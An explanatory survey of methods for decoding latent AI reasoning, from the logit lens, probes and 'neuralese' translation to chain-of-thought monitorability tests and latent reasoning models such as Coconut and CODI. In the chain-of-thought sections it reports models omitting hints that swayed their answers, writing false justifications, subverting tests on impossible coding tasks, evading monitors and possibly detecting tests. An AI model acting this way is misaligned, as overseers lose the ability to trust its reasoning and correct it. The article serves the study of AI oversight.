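# Decoding AI reasoning that is not in language into text, images and other readable forms

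## Reasoning without words, and what it means to decode it

In the study of neural networks, decoding means turning the numbers a network computes with into something a person can read, such as a list of words, a paragraph, a picture or a marked-up map. It matters most when those numbers represent reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in readable text called a chain of thought. But a network can also take several steps towards an answer without writing them down, and some networks can't produce words at all. In those cases, an observer has only long lists of decimals and the available tools for translating them.

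An activation is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input.

### From a vector to a word

Almost every large language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up a starting vector for each, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and a further step that reworks the vector at each position separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something and adds the result back:

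new vector = old vector + what the layer computes from the old vector

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and later layers can read whatever earlier layers have added, unless a layer in between has deleted it.

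After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by its output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one score, or logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The next token depends on the vector at the last position, the only one with access to the whole text so far, so each step reduces that vector to a single token. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and uses a vector of 4,096 numbers at each position.

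Nobody can read those numbers one at a time. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space of the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The 812th number, for example, therefore need not stand for anything. Any meaning lies in directions, which are combinations of many numbers, and decoding requires finding the right combinations.

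### Three places where reasoning leaves language

A model that writes ordinary text can still reason silently within a single pass through its layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin", which it could have memorised as part of a phrase or worked out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. To find out, they built a more readable stand-in for part of the model from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often match a concept a person can label. The resulting diagram showed a group of Texas features between Dallas and Austin, as well as a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. When the same model was asked for a rhyming couplet, its features for "rabbit"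 and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line.

The paper says openly that these examples are selected successes. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned rhymes in about half of the poems. The examples are strong evidence that silent multi-step reasoning happens, but they don't show how common it is, even in that one model.

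A single pass through a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many reasoning steps can follow one another within it. An ordinary model gets past this limit by writing a token and running again, so long reasoning keeps appearing as text. Latent reasoning models can continue reasoning without writing text. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys two main designs. In one, used by Coconut, the model feeds its final vector from one step back in as the next input, in place of a word's vector. In the other, the model applies some of its layers repeatedly to the same vector before it produces a token. These designs are attractive partly because they could be faster, since words such as "so" and "the" take computation to produce and contribute little to the reasoning. Designers also hope that a vector can hold things that a chain of fixed words would lose.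 However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a visible trace, it is unclear whether such a model reasons or merely exploits correlations between inputs and outputs.

Some AI systems have never used language. A network that plays a board game works from positions and moves. A world model, which is a network trained to predict how a scene or a game will change, often works from images and actions. Neither has a vocabulary of English words, but the contents of their representations can be just as definite. Chalmers (2025) observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that map-like representations, such as a mouse's internal map of places, can be true or false of the world even though they are not built like sentences. For a board-game network, a drawing of the board may be a more natural decoding than a paragraph of text.

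### Reading an activation through the vocabulary

The simplest decoder for a language model is the model's own output matrix, which turns the last layer's vector into a score for each word. Every layer's vector has the same length, so a researcher can also apply the matrix to a vector from a middle layer and see which words score highest. This method is called vocabulary projection, but it is better known as the logit lens, the name the blogger nostalgebraist gave it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

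This toy example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model has activations of three numbers and a vocabulary of four words, and is completing the sentence about Dallas. In a middle layer its activation is (0.5, 1.5, 1). The row for "Texas" in the output matrix is (0, 2, 1), so the score for "Texas" is 0 × 0.5 + 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. The later layers then add (1.5, −1, 0), which brings the final activation to (2, 0.5, 1).

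| Word | Row in output matrix | Score in middle layer | Probability | Score in last layer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 12% | 5 | 84% |
| Texas | (0, 2, 1) | 4 | 86% | 2 | 4% |
| Sacramento | (2, 0, −1) | 0 | 2% | 3 | 11% |
| the | (−1, −1, 0) | −2 | under 1% | −2.5 | under 1% |

The model outputs "Austin". Projection in the middle layer turns up "Texas", a word the model never writes. (Real models also rescale the vector before the multiplication, a step the example leaves out.)

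On GPT-2, the readings were often sensible. In *interpreting GPT*, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and later ones refined the guess. After "GPT-3, an", for example, the intermediate guesses included "enormous" and "massive". *What do your logits know?* cites experiments in which the projected words also contained information about facts the model had been instructed not to reveal.

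Nothing in the design guarantees that a matrix made for the last layer will work on an earlier one. Layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the same encoding throughout, but a model could change encodings partway through and still compute exactly the same answers. For example, the toy model's middle layers could store the first two numbers in swapped order, and a later layer could swap them back. The middle activation would then be (1.5, 0.5, 1), and projection would give "Austin" a score of 4 and "Texas" a score of 2. That reading would seem clear and plausible, but it would be wrong because the network is still at the Texas step.

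Real models do drift in this way. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues found that the plain lens failed to give plausible predictions on two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Their tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer, which converts that layer's code into the last layer's before the projection. It works on more models, but some of what a trained decoder outputs may come from its training rather than from the activation, a tendency known as the decoder prior.

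### Probes and interventions

Vocabulary projection produces only single tokens, while a probe can test for any fact a researcher can label. To build a probe, researchers collect activations from many inputs, label each input by whether the fact holds, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activation alone. Chalmers describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a network they had trained to play Othello, a game of black and white discs on a grid. One probe predicted whether there was a black disc on square e4, others covered the remaining squares, and together they gave a picture of the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the error rate as 1.7%.

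Such a number needs something to compare it with. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Probes do surprisingly well even on networks with random weights, because a scrambled version of the input is still a version of the input. A probe with enough capacity can also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, test for this by giving the probe the same activations with randomly assigned labels, which it can only learn by rote:

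selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

They found that simple linear probes tend to have high selectivity, while more complex probes can have high accuracy but low selectivity. When that happens, much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself.

Even a selective probe shows only that an activation correlates with a fact. To test whether the network uses the information the probe found, researchers make a causal intervention, changing the activation and observing the network's behaviour. In the Othello experiment, they changed an activation so that it represented the black disc on e4 as white, and the network's moves then fit the altered board. Lindsey and colleagues ran an equivalent test on the Dallas sentence. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. If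 the model had relied on a memorised direct link from Dallas to Austin, the swap would not have produced that answer.

Activation patching is a common form of intervention. *MicroLens* (2026) defines it as replacing the vector at one layer and position with its value from another prompt and measuring the effect. In a well-known example that Chalmers retells, Meng and colleagues gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the answer "Paris" disappeared, and then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought it back. Apart from the very last step, certain activations in the middle layers mattered most. Retraining the model around that spot can make it place the tower in Rome and even recommend flying there to see it, but the prompt "Rome has a tower called" still does not produce "The Eiffel Tower". The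 researchers had found something that drives the answer, but calling it the model's belief about where the tower is seems too strong.

### "Translating Neuralese"

Researchers faced the problem of reading vectors that pass between networks well before latent reasoning models existed. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied pairs of artificial agents that learn to cooperate by sending each other vectors. In their main example, two cars must cross an intersection without seeing each other. The agents learn to avoid collisions, so the messages must carry something useful, but it could be exact coordinates at every moment or just an announcement on entering and leaving the intersection. Andreas and colleagues suggested the name "neuralese" for this artificial language. The word is now used for any numeric code in which networks reason or communicate.

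Translators between two human languages learn from texts that exist in both. No such texts exist for neuralese, and agents and people in the same situation may not say the same thing. Andreas and colleagues therefore treated a neuralese vector and an English phrase as having the same meaning if both lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

Formally, let *x*ₐ be the situation of the speaker, *x*ᵦ that of the listener, and *z* the message. The belief that the message induces is the probability distribution

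β(*z*, *x*ᵦ) = *p*(*x*ₐ | *z*, *x*ᵦ)

which gives, for each situation the speaker might be in, how likely it is in light of the message and of what the listener already sees. The mismatch *q* between a vector and a phrase is the average distance between the two beliefs they induce, taken over the contexts in which they occur. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. To translate a vector, one computes *q* for every phrase in the list and takes the phrase with the lowest value.

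A translator could instead match messages by what listeners do in response. Andreas and colleagues rejected that option, using an example in which a speaker sees one of three shapes and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the shape's size. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives the listener the most accurate belief about the shape, but in this game only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the correct lever, "large". Choosing translations only by their results would therefore mean using "few" and leaving the listener with a false belief about the shape. That is a failure in a tool meant to help people understand a system, even if the listener always pulls the correct lever.

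In theory, matching beliefs loses little performance. In an idealised game with rewards between 0 and 1, a mismatch of *D* lowers the players' expected reward by at most √(2*D*), so a mismatch of 0.02 lowers it by at most 0.2. In experiments where one agent had to indicate a colour or a picture of a bird, belief matching beat both random translation and a conventional method that picks the phrase most likely to occur in the same situations. With colours, listeners did slightly better on translated agent messages than on human ones. In the harder driving game, a simulated human listener had to tell from a translated message which of two situations the speaker had been in. It was right 57% of the time with belief matching, 50% with random phrases and 45% with the conventional method. The same listener was right 77% of the time on messages written by people, and the agents' own listener was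 right 85% of the time on the raw vectors. Most of what the vectors conveyed to another agent therefore did not reach the simulated human.

The list of phrases, which came from human players, may be part of the problem, because the procedure always returns the closest phrase, even when it is a poor match. The criterion also needs a known set of situations that a message could be about. A driving game has such a set, but there is none when a language model works silently through an open-ended question.

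### Three questions to put to every case

Decoding an activation raises three questions: whether the information is in the activation, whether the model uses it, and whether the decoder states it correctly. The answers can differ, and people often mistake evidence on one question for evidence on another.

Chalmers traces the difference between presence and use to two long-standing philosophical accounts of what makes an internal state represent something. One is based on what the state correlates with, which probes test, and the other on what the state causes, which interventions test. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues that shows the two can diverge in practice. The researchers trained models on data in which a certain linguistic property was the same in every example, so the task gave the models no reason to use it. Probes could still learn to predict the property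 from the models' activations.

A decoder can name the right concepts and still not correctly state what the network is doing with them. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system. The system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and a list of top-scoring words could look the same in either case. Even a full sentence doesn't show whether its content is a goal, a prediction or a supposition. Interventions alone don't settle this, because, as the hexagon puzzle suggests, a wrong description can still lead to the right action.

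A correct description of an activation may also be false about the world. The philosopher Harding holds that an activation represents a property only if it could in principle misrepresent it. *Representation in large language models* (2025), which sets out Harding's criteria, questions whether this condition belongs in the definition, but the possibility of misrepresentation still matters when testing decoders. If the Othello network represents a disc incorrectly, a faithful decoder should draw the board with the same mistake, and a checker who compares the drawing with the real game will wrongly count that mistake against the decoder.

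In Othello, researchers can compare the decoded board with the real one. Chalmers notes that training a probe requires knowing when the fact in question is true, which is easy in games and miniature worlds and much harder in realistic cases. If a decoder describes a language model's wordless reasoning in free prose, researchers may have no known correct answer to check it against.

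## What written chains of thought reveal and leave out

A chain of thought (CoT) is already in words, so it needs no decoder. It still needs checking, because it can read smoothly and leave out what produced the answer, just as a decoded activation can. The CoT is also the baseline for every decoder, because a decoder is worth building only if it gives readers something the CoT doesn't.

### The hint test

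Nobody can lay a CoT beside the computation behind it and compare the two line by line. Researchers therefore plant a cause of their own in the prompt and check whether the text mentions it. In its simplest form the test has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
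3. Keep only the questions on which the answer switched to the hinted option.
4. Read the CoTs for those questions and count how many acknowledge the hint.

If a model switches its answer on 200 questions when given a hint, and 50 of those chains of thought mention the hint, the score is 25%. Barring chance, the hint caused all 200 switches, so the other 150 chains of thought left out something that affected the answer.

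Tests of this kind go back at least to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that a bias or hint strongly influenced a model's answers but rarely appeared in its CoT (cited in Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*). Models of that time wrote out their steps because a prompt told them to, whereas today's reasoning models learn to do it through reinforcement learning that rewards good final answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, suggest that the newer models' CoT may be more revealing because training mostly leaves it ungraded, which puts less pressure on it to look helpful and harmless.

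In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the test to two reasoning models. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The CoTs often contained false arguments for those answers and no mention of the hints. Both models are old as of late 2026, and the rates may not hold for current ones.

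An unmentioned hint doesn't make the whole text false. In work covered by Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps even when the text never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. If a hint points to D and the model then works through a valid argument for D, that argument may have played a real part in the answer, even if the model would never have tried it without the hint.

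Chance complicates the count too. Models usually draw their words at random from a probability distribution, so an answer can switch to D without any help from the hint. Earlier tests mostly got round this by making the output deterministic. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, keep the randomness and work out how many of the matching answers the hint must have caused. In their example, a model with no hint guesses among four options and so picks the hinted one 25% of the time. Given the hint, it follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, which makes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85%. Then

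minimum share due to the hint = (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 0.71

The true share is 0.8 / 0.85, or about 94%, but a researcher who sees only the answers can't know that. If a monitor, a second model that reads the first one's output, detects the hint's influence in 35% of the matching answers, its score is 0.35 / 0.71, or about 0.5. Using the true share would give 0.37. The method tends to overstate the score, so a low score is hard to blame on the method.

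### Why hard tasks push reasoning into text

Copying a hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it in one pass through its layers, then write an argument that played no part in its choice. Korbak and colleagues, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argue that the way a transformer is built makes longer reasoning different.

In a single pass, a 32-layer model can do at most 32 layers' worth of steps in sequence. Attention to earlier positions doesn't raise this limit, because each layer can read those positions only from the layers below it. To get a result from layer 30 back into layer 5, the model has to write a token. Writing 1,000 tokens raises the limit to about 32,000 layers' worth of steps. The text serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long chain of steps has to go through it.

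This argument guarantees only that the text contains information the model uses. People might not be able to read it, since a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect readable English by default, because models learn from so much human writing before they learn to reason. They also distinguish the *necessity* of thinking out loud, when a task is too hard to do silently, from the *propensity* to do so even when it isn't needed. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, but Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of this openness comes from necessity. A change in training could remove the propensity, but models would still need to think out loud on tasks that are too hard to do silently.

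Early evidence supported the argument. Bürger and colleagues report that only two earlier experiments, one by Emmons and colleagues and one by Greenblatt and colleagues, involved a model that demonstrably needed its chain of thought. Both found that monitoring was perfect or nearly perfect. Emmons and colleagues interpreted the failures in hint tests as rationalisations of answers the model had already reached.

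Bürger and colleagues found failures that rationalisation can't explain. They point out that a model may need its chain of thought for a task without needing it to take into account the factor a monitor is looking for. Their scheme has four levels, which they illustrate with a model diagnosing a patient and a monitor checking whether the patient's age affected the diagnosis.

| Level | Condition | Diagnosis example |
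|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model may not need the CoT at all | It can name the disease straight away |
| 1 | The model needs the CoT to reach the answer | It must convert laboratory values in writing, but can allow for age in one pass |
| 2 | The model can't process the factor separately from the CoT | Age slightly biases many of the written steps |
| 3.*m* | The model must devote at least *m* passes in a row mainly to the factor | It has to reason at length about the patient's age |

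The researchers counted a case as level 1 only if the probability of the target answer was below 1% when the model answered without a CoT. Including the attribute also had to raise the rate of the target answer by more than 8 percentage points. They used the formula from the hint example to calculate the minimum share of answers that the attribute influenced. On a hard medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required a CoT, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The CoTs almost never mentioned either influence. Across four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, the researchers found failures at levels 0, 1 and 2.

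The method shows that some answers depended on the attribute, but not which ones. It also assumes that an attribute with an effect of this size is one of the key factors a good CoT should mention. Some readers will find that too strict, since a physician's notes might not explain the role of the patient's sex either. But the models almost never reached the answer without these CoTs, so the CoTs can't be dismissed as explanations written after the fact. Bürger and colleagues still expect text to become reliable at level 3 when *m* is large enough. If they are right, the argument from hard tasks gives much stronger assurance against a long, deliberate scheme than against a bias.

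That is still a good reason to preserve readable CoTs, and Korbak and colleagues list several ways developers might lose them. Developers might grade the CoT directly, for example to make it shorter or more polite, and so teach models to write text that looks good. More reinforcement learning on results alone might let the language drift away from English. A new architecture might carry long reasoning in vectors, so that models no longer need to write it out. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when choosing an architecture or deciding whether to deploy a model. They think a developer could still reasonably grade the reasoning if doing so greatly improved a model's behaviour and reduced monitorability only a little.

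### Measuring monitorability

Faithfulness is how well the text matches the computation, while monitorability is whether an observer can predict some property of the model's behaviour from what they see. A CoT can have one without the other. For example, it might misdescribe how the model did a sum but mention a plan to tamper with a test. It would be unfaithful about the sum, but a monitor could still use it to detect the tampering. Monitorability also depends on the reader. Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful text in French and a monitor that doesn't understand French.

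Guan and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, built a suite of tests for which they could establish the right answer without reading the CoT. The *intervention* tests extend the hint test to more natural situations. In one, the model diagnoses a patient from case notes, and the researchers add the patient's opinion of what is wrong. The monitor must detect whether the addition influenced the diagnosis. *Process* tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. In one, the model calculates the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Human experts identified three routes to the answer, including one that uses the Lorentz factor. A model that answers correctly almost certainly took one of these routes, and the monitor has to find evidence of it. *Outcome-property* tests check for a property of the result. For instance, if a coding task is impossible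 but the model's code passes the task's tests, the model must have subverted them.

The score multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that answers at random gets a g-mean² of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that raises the alarm every time gets zero. The measure can also be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates. If a monitor is right 99% of the time on both good and bad runs, and one run in a hundred is bad, half of its alarms are false. A measure based on the share of correct alarms would therefore drop sharply, but g-mean² stays at 0.98. For intervention tests, the researchers replace the true positive rate with the score based on the minimum share due to the hint.

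Guan and colleagues ran each test with three monitors. One saw only the chain of thought (CoT), another saw only actions and final answers, and the third saw everything. On average, the CoT-only monitor performed much better than the one that saw only actions and answers, and longer CoTs were easier to monitor. A developer could get similar ability from a smaller model that reasons for longer, which would be easier to monitor but need more computing power. Two large reinforcement learning runs caused no lasting decline in monitorability, although the researchers warn against generalising from two experiments.

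*Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a critique posted on LessWrong, accepts the suite as a step forward but objects that much of it doesn't measure whether misbehaviour can be caught. At best, intervention tests show how well a model communicates what affected its answer, and process tests show how well it spells out its steps. Only the outcome-property tests deal with harmful actions. The objection is fair if the aim is to certify a monitor as safe. The intervention and process tests are more useful for comparing text with decoded activations, because they check whether the text mentions particular influences and steps.

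A good score also doesn't rule out hidden reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma, a model that produces text in blocks called canvases, scores about the same on these tests as the ordinary Gemma model. The researchers still suspect that it sometimes reasons in ways that aren't transparent. The scores may be similar partly because the answers were long enough to span many canvases, and the model reasons from one canvas to the next in sequence, as an ordinary model does from token to token.

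### A decline in late 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a clear fall in monitorability. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) states that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to include incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds that its findings rest largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. That caveat matters for judging evasion, but it doesn't cover the standard suite, where Astra also scored lower without that instruction.

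OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, at most chain-of-thought (CoT) lengths, a monitor reading only the CoT did worse on Astra than on Sol. The main reason is that Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing. In several tests, including one built on impossible coding tasks, the difference in monitor performance largely disappeared when the researchers compared longer CoTs of equal length. It remained in a test of destructive actions and in the test that adds a patient's opinion. In the patient test, the opinion shifted Astra's diagnoses overall, but the CoTs gave what looked like independent medical reasons.

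Some of the difference was in the wording. On the impossible coding tasks, Sol's CoT tended to describe a workaround as a way to bypass the constraint, while Astra's often described it as ordinary modular code. OpenAI calls this pattern consistent with more motivated reasoning, but doesn't take it as proof of deliberate concealment. However, monitors that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of that gain is real, since Astra's final answers acknowledged the hint or the patient's opinion more often in two tests, but other parts came from quirks in the tests.

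Astra's ability to solve problems without CoT may matter more in the long run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models competition mathematics problems and allowed them no CoT. Sol succeeded half the time on problems that take people 3.6 minutes, while Astra did so on problems that take 30.9 minutes. AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. Even a much smaller increase would weaken the argument from hard tasks, because models could finish more tasks without CoT.

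Astra also has far more control over what its CoT contains. In the first results OpenAI published on this ability, covered in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about the form or content of its CoT only 0.3% of the time at a length of 10,000 characters. In later tests with shorter texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the rate was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When Astra was asked a history question and told to think about something else, it filled its CoT with descriptions of a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug and still gave the right answer. OpenAI is still looking for the cause but is quite confident that it isn't an architectural change, such as the looped design that Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) attributes to Astra.

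OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better at evading them in some tests.

Adding the CoT can even make a monitor worse. Exame reports on a simulation in which AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to check records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full CoT. This is a single result, and it runs against the pattern that Guan and colleagues found across their suite. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain it or give the number of records. A plausible justification may have made the actions look acceptable, or the two models may have similar blind spots, which AISI raises as a general risk with related models.

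Developers have begun to monitor more than the written reasoning. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that first uses probes on the model's activations, then has other models read its reasoning and tool use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) had already suggested training a separate model to translate a system's reasoning into text that a monitor can read, if the system's own chain of thought stopped being readable.

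### Is the reasoning latent anyway?

Wang (2026) takes a more radical view in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, arguing that researchers should by default treat reasoning as a path through the model's internal states and the CoT as a partial interface to it. Wang compares this hypothesis with two rivals: that reasoning happens mainly in the visible text, and that most of the benefit comes from extra computation, whatever form it takes.

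The competing explanations lead to different predictions. If a CoT helps because of what its text means, then changing an intermediate step should change the answer, and meaningless text of the same length shouldn't help. But Wang notes that on some tasks, filler text preserves much of the benefit of a CoT. If a CoT helped only by adding computation, it would be hard to see why particular internal states matter so much. Yet researchers have improved reasoning by adjusting a few internal features, with no CoT at all, and have found that activations can indicate whether an answer will be correct before the text reaches the answer. Wang takes these results as support for the latent view.

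The evidence about timing is weaker than it looks. A model computes every word in its activations before writing it, so on any theory the internal state will be somewhat ahead of the text. Timing supports the latent view only if the gap is long or the text and the internal state disagree. The experiments on internal features are stronger evidence, but Wang concedes that not all of them compare methods with equal amounts of computation. Wang also criticises the extra-computation account because it can be made to fit almost any result after the fact, but the latent view has a similar problem, since it allows the text sometimes to report the internal state and sometimes to alter it.

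The layer argument from Korbak and colleagues also limits the claim. On a task too long for one pass, the CoT is part of the mechanism, even though activations carry out the computation between one token and the next. Wang acknowledges that tasks which force a model to break its work into explicit steps may favour the text-based view. The body of the paper therefore defends a narrower position than its title. It treats the claim as a default that could change if altering the text had more effect than altering the internal states under equal computation. In that form the claim is reasonable for tasks a model can do without writing out its steps. On AISI's figures, Astra can do many more of these than Sol could.

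### What the text misses

Steps that a model completes within a single pass may leave no trace in the text. In Lindsey and colleagues' study of rhyming, the model had candidate rhymes active before it began the line, but nothing it wrote recorded them. Astra's results in mathematics without a chain of thought suggest that such unwritten work can now be substantial. Even when the text includes a derivation, a reader cannot tell whether the model worked through it before reaching the answer.

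A chain of thought can show a model's reasoning steps but omit its motives. If a model deliberately fails a test of dangerous abilities, its wrong answers are harmless in themselves, but its reason for giving them matters. The CoTs in the patient-opinion test contained plenty of medical reasoning but didn't mention the influence that had swayed the diagnosis. A model may also detect that it is being tested without writing this down, and thezvi believes Astra already does this. Korbak and colleagues warn against treating a harmless-looking CoT as strong evidence of safety when the model didn't need a CoT to do the task, because harmful reasoning may have taken place in the activations.

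Other content is hard to put into words. A factor such as age may slightly affect dozens of steps, so no single sentence would be the natural place to mention it. Bürger and colleagues accept that a CoT can't describe every influence in full, since that would amount to copying out the whole computation. The words a model does write can also be hard to understand. AISI found that Astra reasons in a compressed style, with more unclear phrases than before, and expects that context would explain only some of them.

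## Reading the hidden steps of Coconut and CODI as words

Coconut and CODI are two methods for training a language model to do its intermediate reasoning in vectors and write only the answer, which leaves no chain of thought to read. They are convenient test cases for decoding because the models are small and public, and are trained on problems with known written solutions. Researchers can therefore decode a vector and check whether the result contains a step of a correct solution.

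### A vector in place of a word

A model that reasons in text reduces its last hidden state (the activation at the current position after the final layer) to a single token before each new step. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, left out this reduction. Their method, Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), uses the hidden state itself as the next input:

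*e*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*h*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is the last hidden state at step *t*, and *e*ₜ₊₁ is the vector that enters the first layer at the next step. In Coconut, *g* leaves *h*ₜ unchanged. In CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, *g* is a small trained network. Each *h*ₜ is a latent thought. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode, and another marker switches it back to text after a fixed number of latent thoughts, usually six.

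This loop lets the model take more steps than fit into one pass, as writing tokens does. But a latent thought doesn't force the model to settle on one word. In the small version of GPT-2, each latent thought passes on 768 numbers.

Vocabulary projection is a natural way to read these vectors because in text mode the model would apply the same matrix to the same hidden state to choose its next word. Changes in encoding between layers are therefore less of a concern than when projecting vectors from middle layers. But in latent mode the model doesn't have to produce a word from the vector, so the projected words may not mean anything.

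### How the models learn to leave out the text

Coconut's training starts with written solutions and replaces their steps with latent thoughts, one step at a time. In one problem from GSM8k, a dataset of grade-school arithmetic problems, Carmen needs 10 minutes for each crossword and 5 for each sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The model first learns to write all three. At the next stage, two latent thoughts replace the first step, and the model writes the other two. Then four latent thoughts replace the first two steps, and this continues until the model writes only the answer. At stage *k*, *k* × *c* latent thoughts replace the first *k* steps, where *c* is the number of latent thoughts per written step. Here, *c* is 2.

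The training loss covers only the remaining text, so a latent thought doesn't have to encode the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict what comes next. Removing the steps gradually greatly improves accuracy. Hao and colleagues report that Coconut built on GPT-2 reached 34.1% on GSM8k, but only 14.4% when trained on the final stage alone. That is slightly below the 16.5% of a model trained to answer without reasoning. A model that wrote out its reasoning reached 42.9%.

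CODI has no stages. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, describe how a single network learns as both teacher and student. As the teacher, it writes out a chain of thought and then the answer. As the student, it passes through six latent thoughts and then answers. The total loss is

*L* = α*L*(latent) + β*L*(written) + δ*L*(distillation)

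The first two terms penalise wrong output from the model as teacher and as student. The distillation term adds up the absolute differences between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at the point where they produce the answer. This pushes the student to match the teacher's hidden state at that point, regardless of its intermediate steps. The Greek letters are weights. Again, no term specifies what any single latent thought should contain.

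### Does the model need its latent thoughts?

A decoded latent thought explains an answer only if the model relied on it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, therefore began by removing latent thoughts. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about a billion). They used an augmented version of GSM8k and two logic datasets, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, in which the model must follow chains of invented facts such as "every yimpus is a jompus".

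In their early-stopping test, they inserted the marker that ends latent mode after zero, one, two or more latent thoughts and compared each answer with the model's answer after all six. They recorded when the answer first matched and when it stopped changing. For example, if the answer first matched after two latent thoughts, then changed again and settled after four, the model needed four of its six.

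On the logic datasets, the models needed almost none of their latent thoughts. The GPT-2 version of Coconut reached its final ProsQA answer after 0% of them and CODI after 4%, while a model that reasoned in text needed 98% of its written steps. On arithmetic, Coconut used 69% and CODI 54%, while the Llama versions used 23% and 38% respectively.

Latent thoughts could still contribute to an answer that stays the same, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also replaced each one with the average vector for its position, which removes anything specific to the problem. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points on the logic datasets but fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points on arithmetic.

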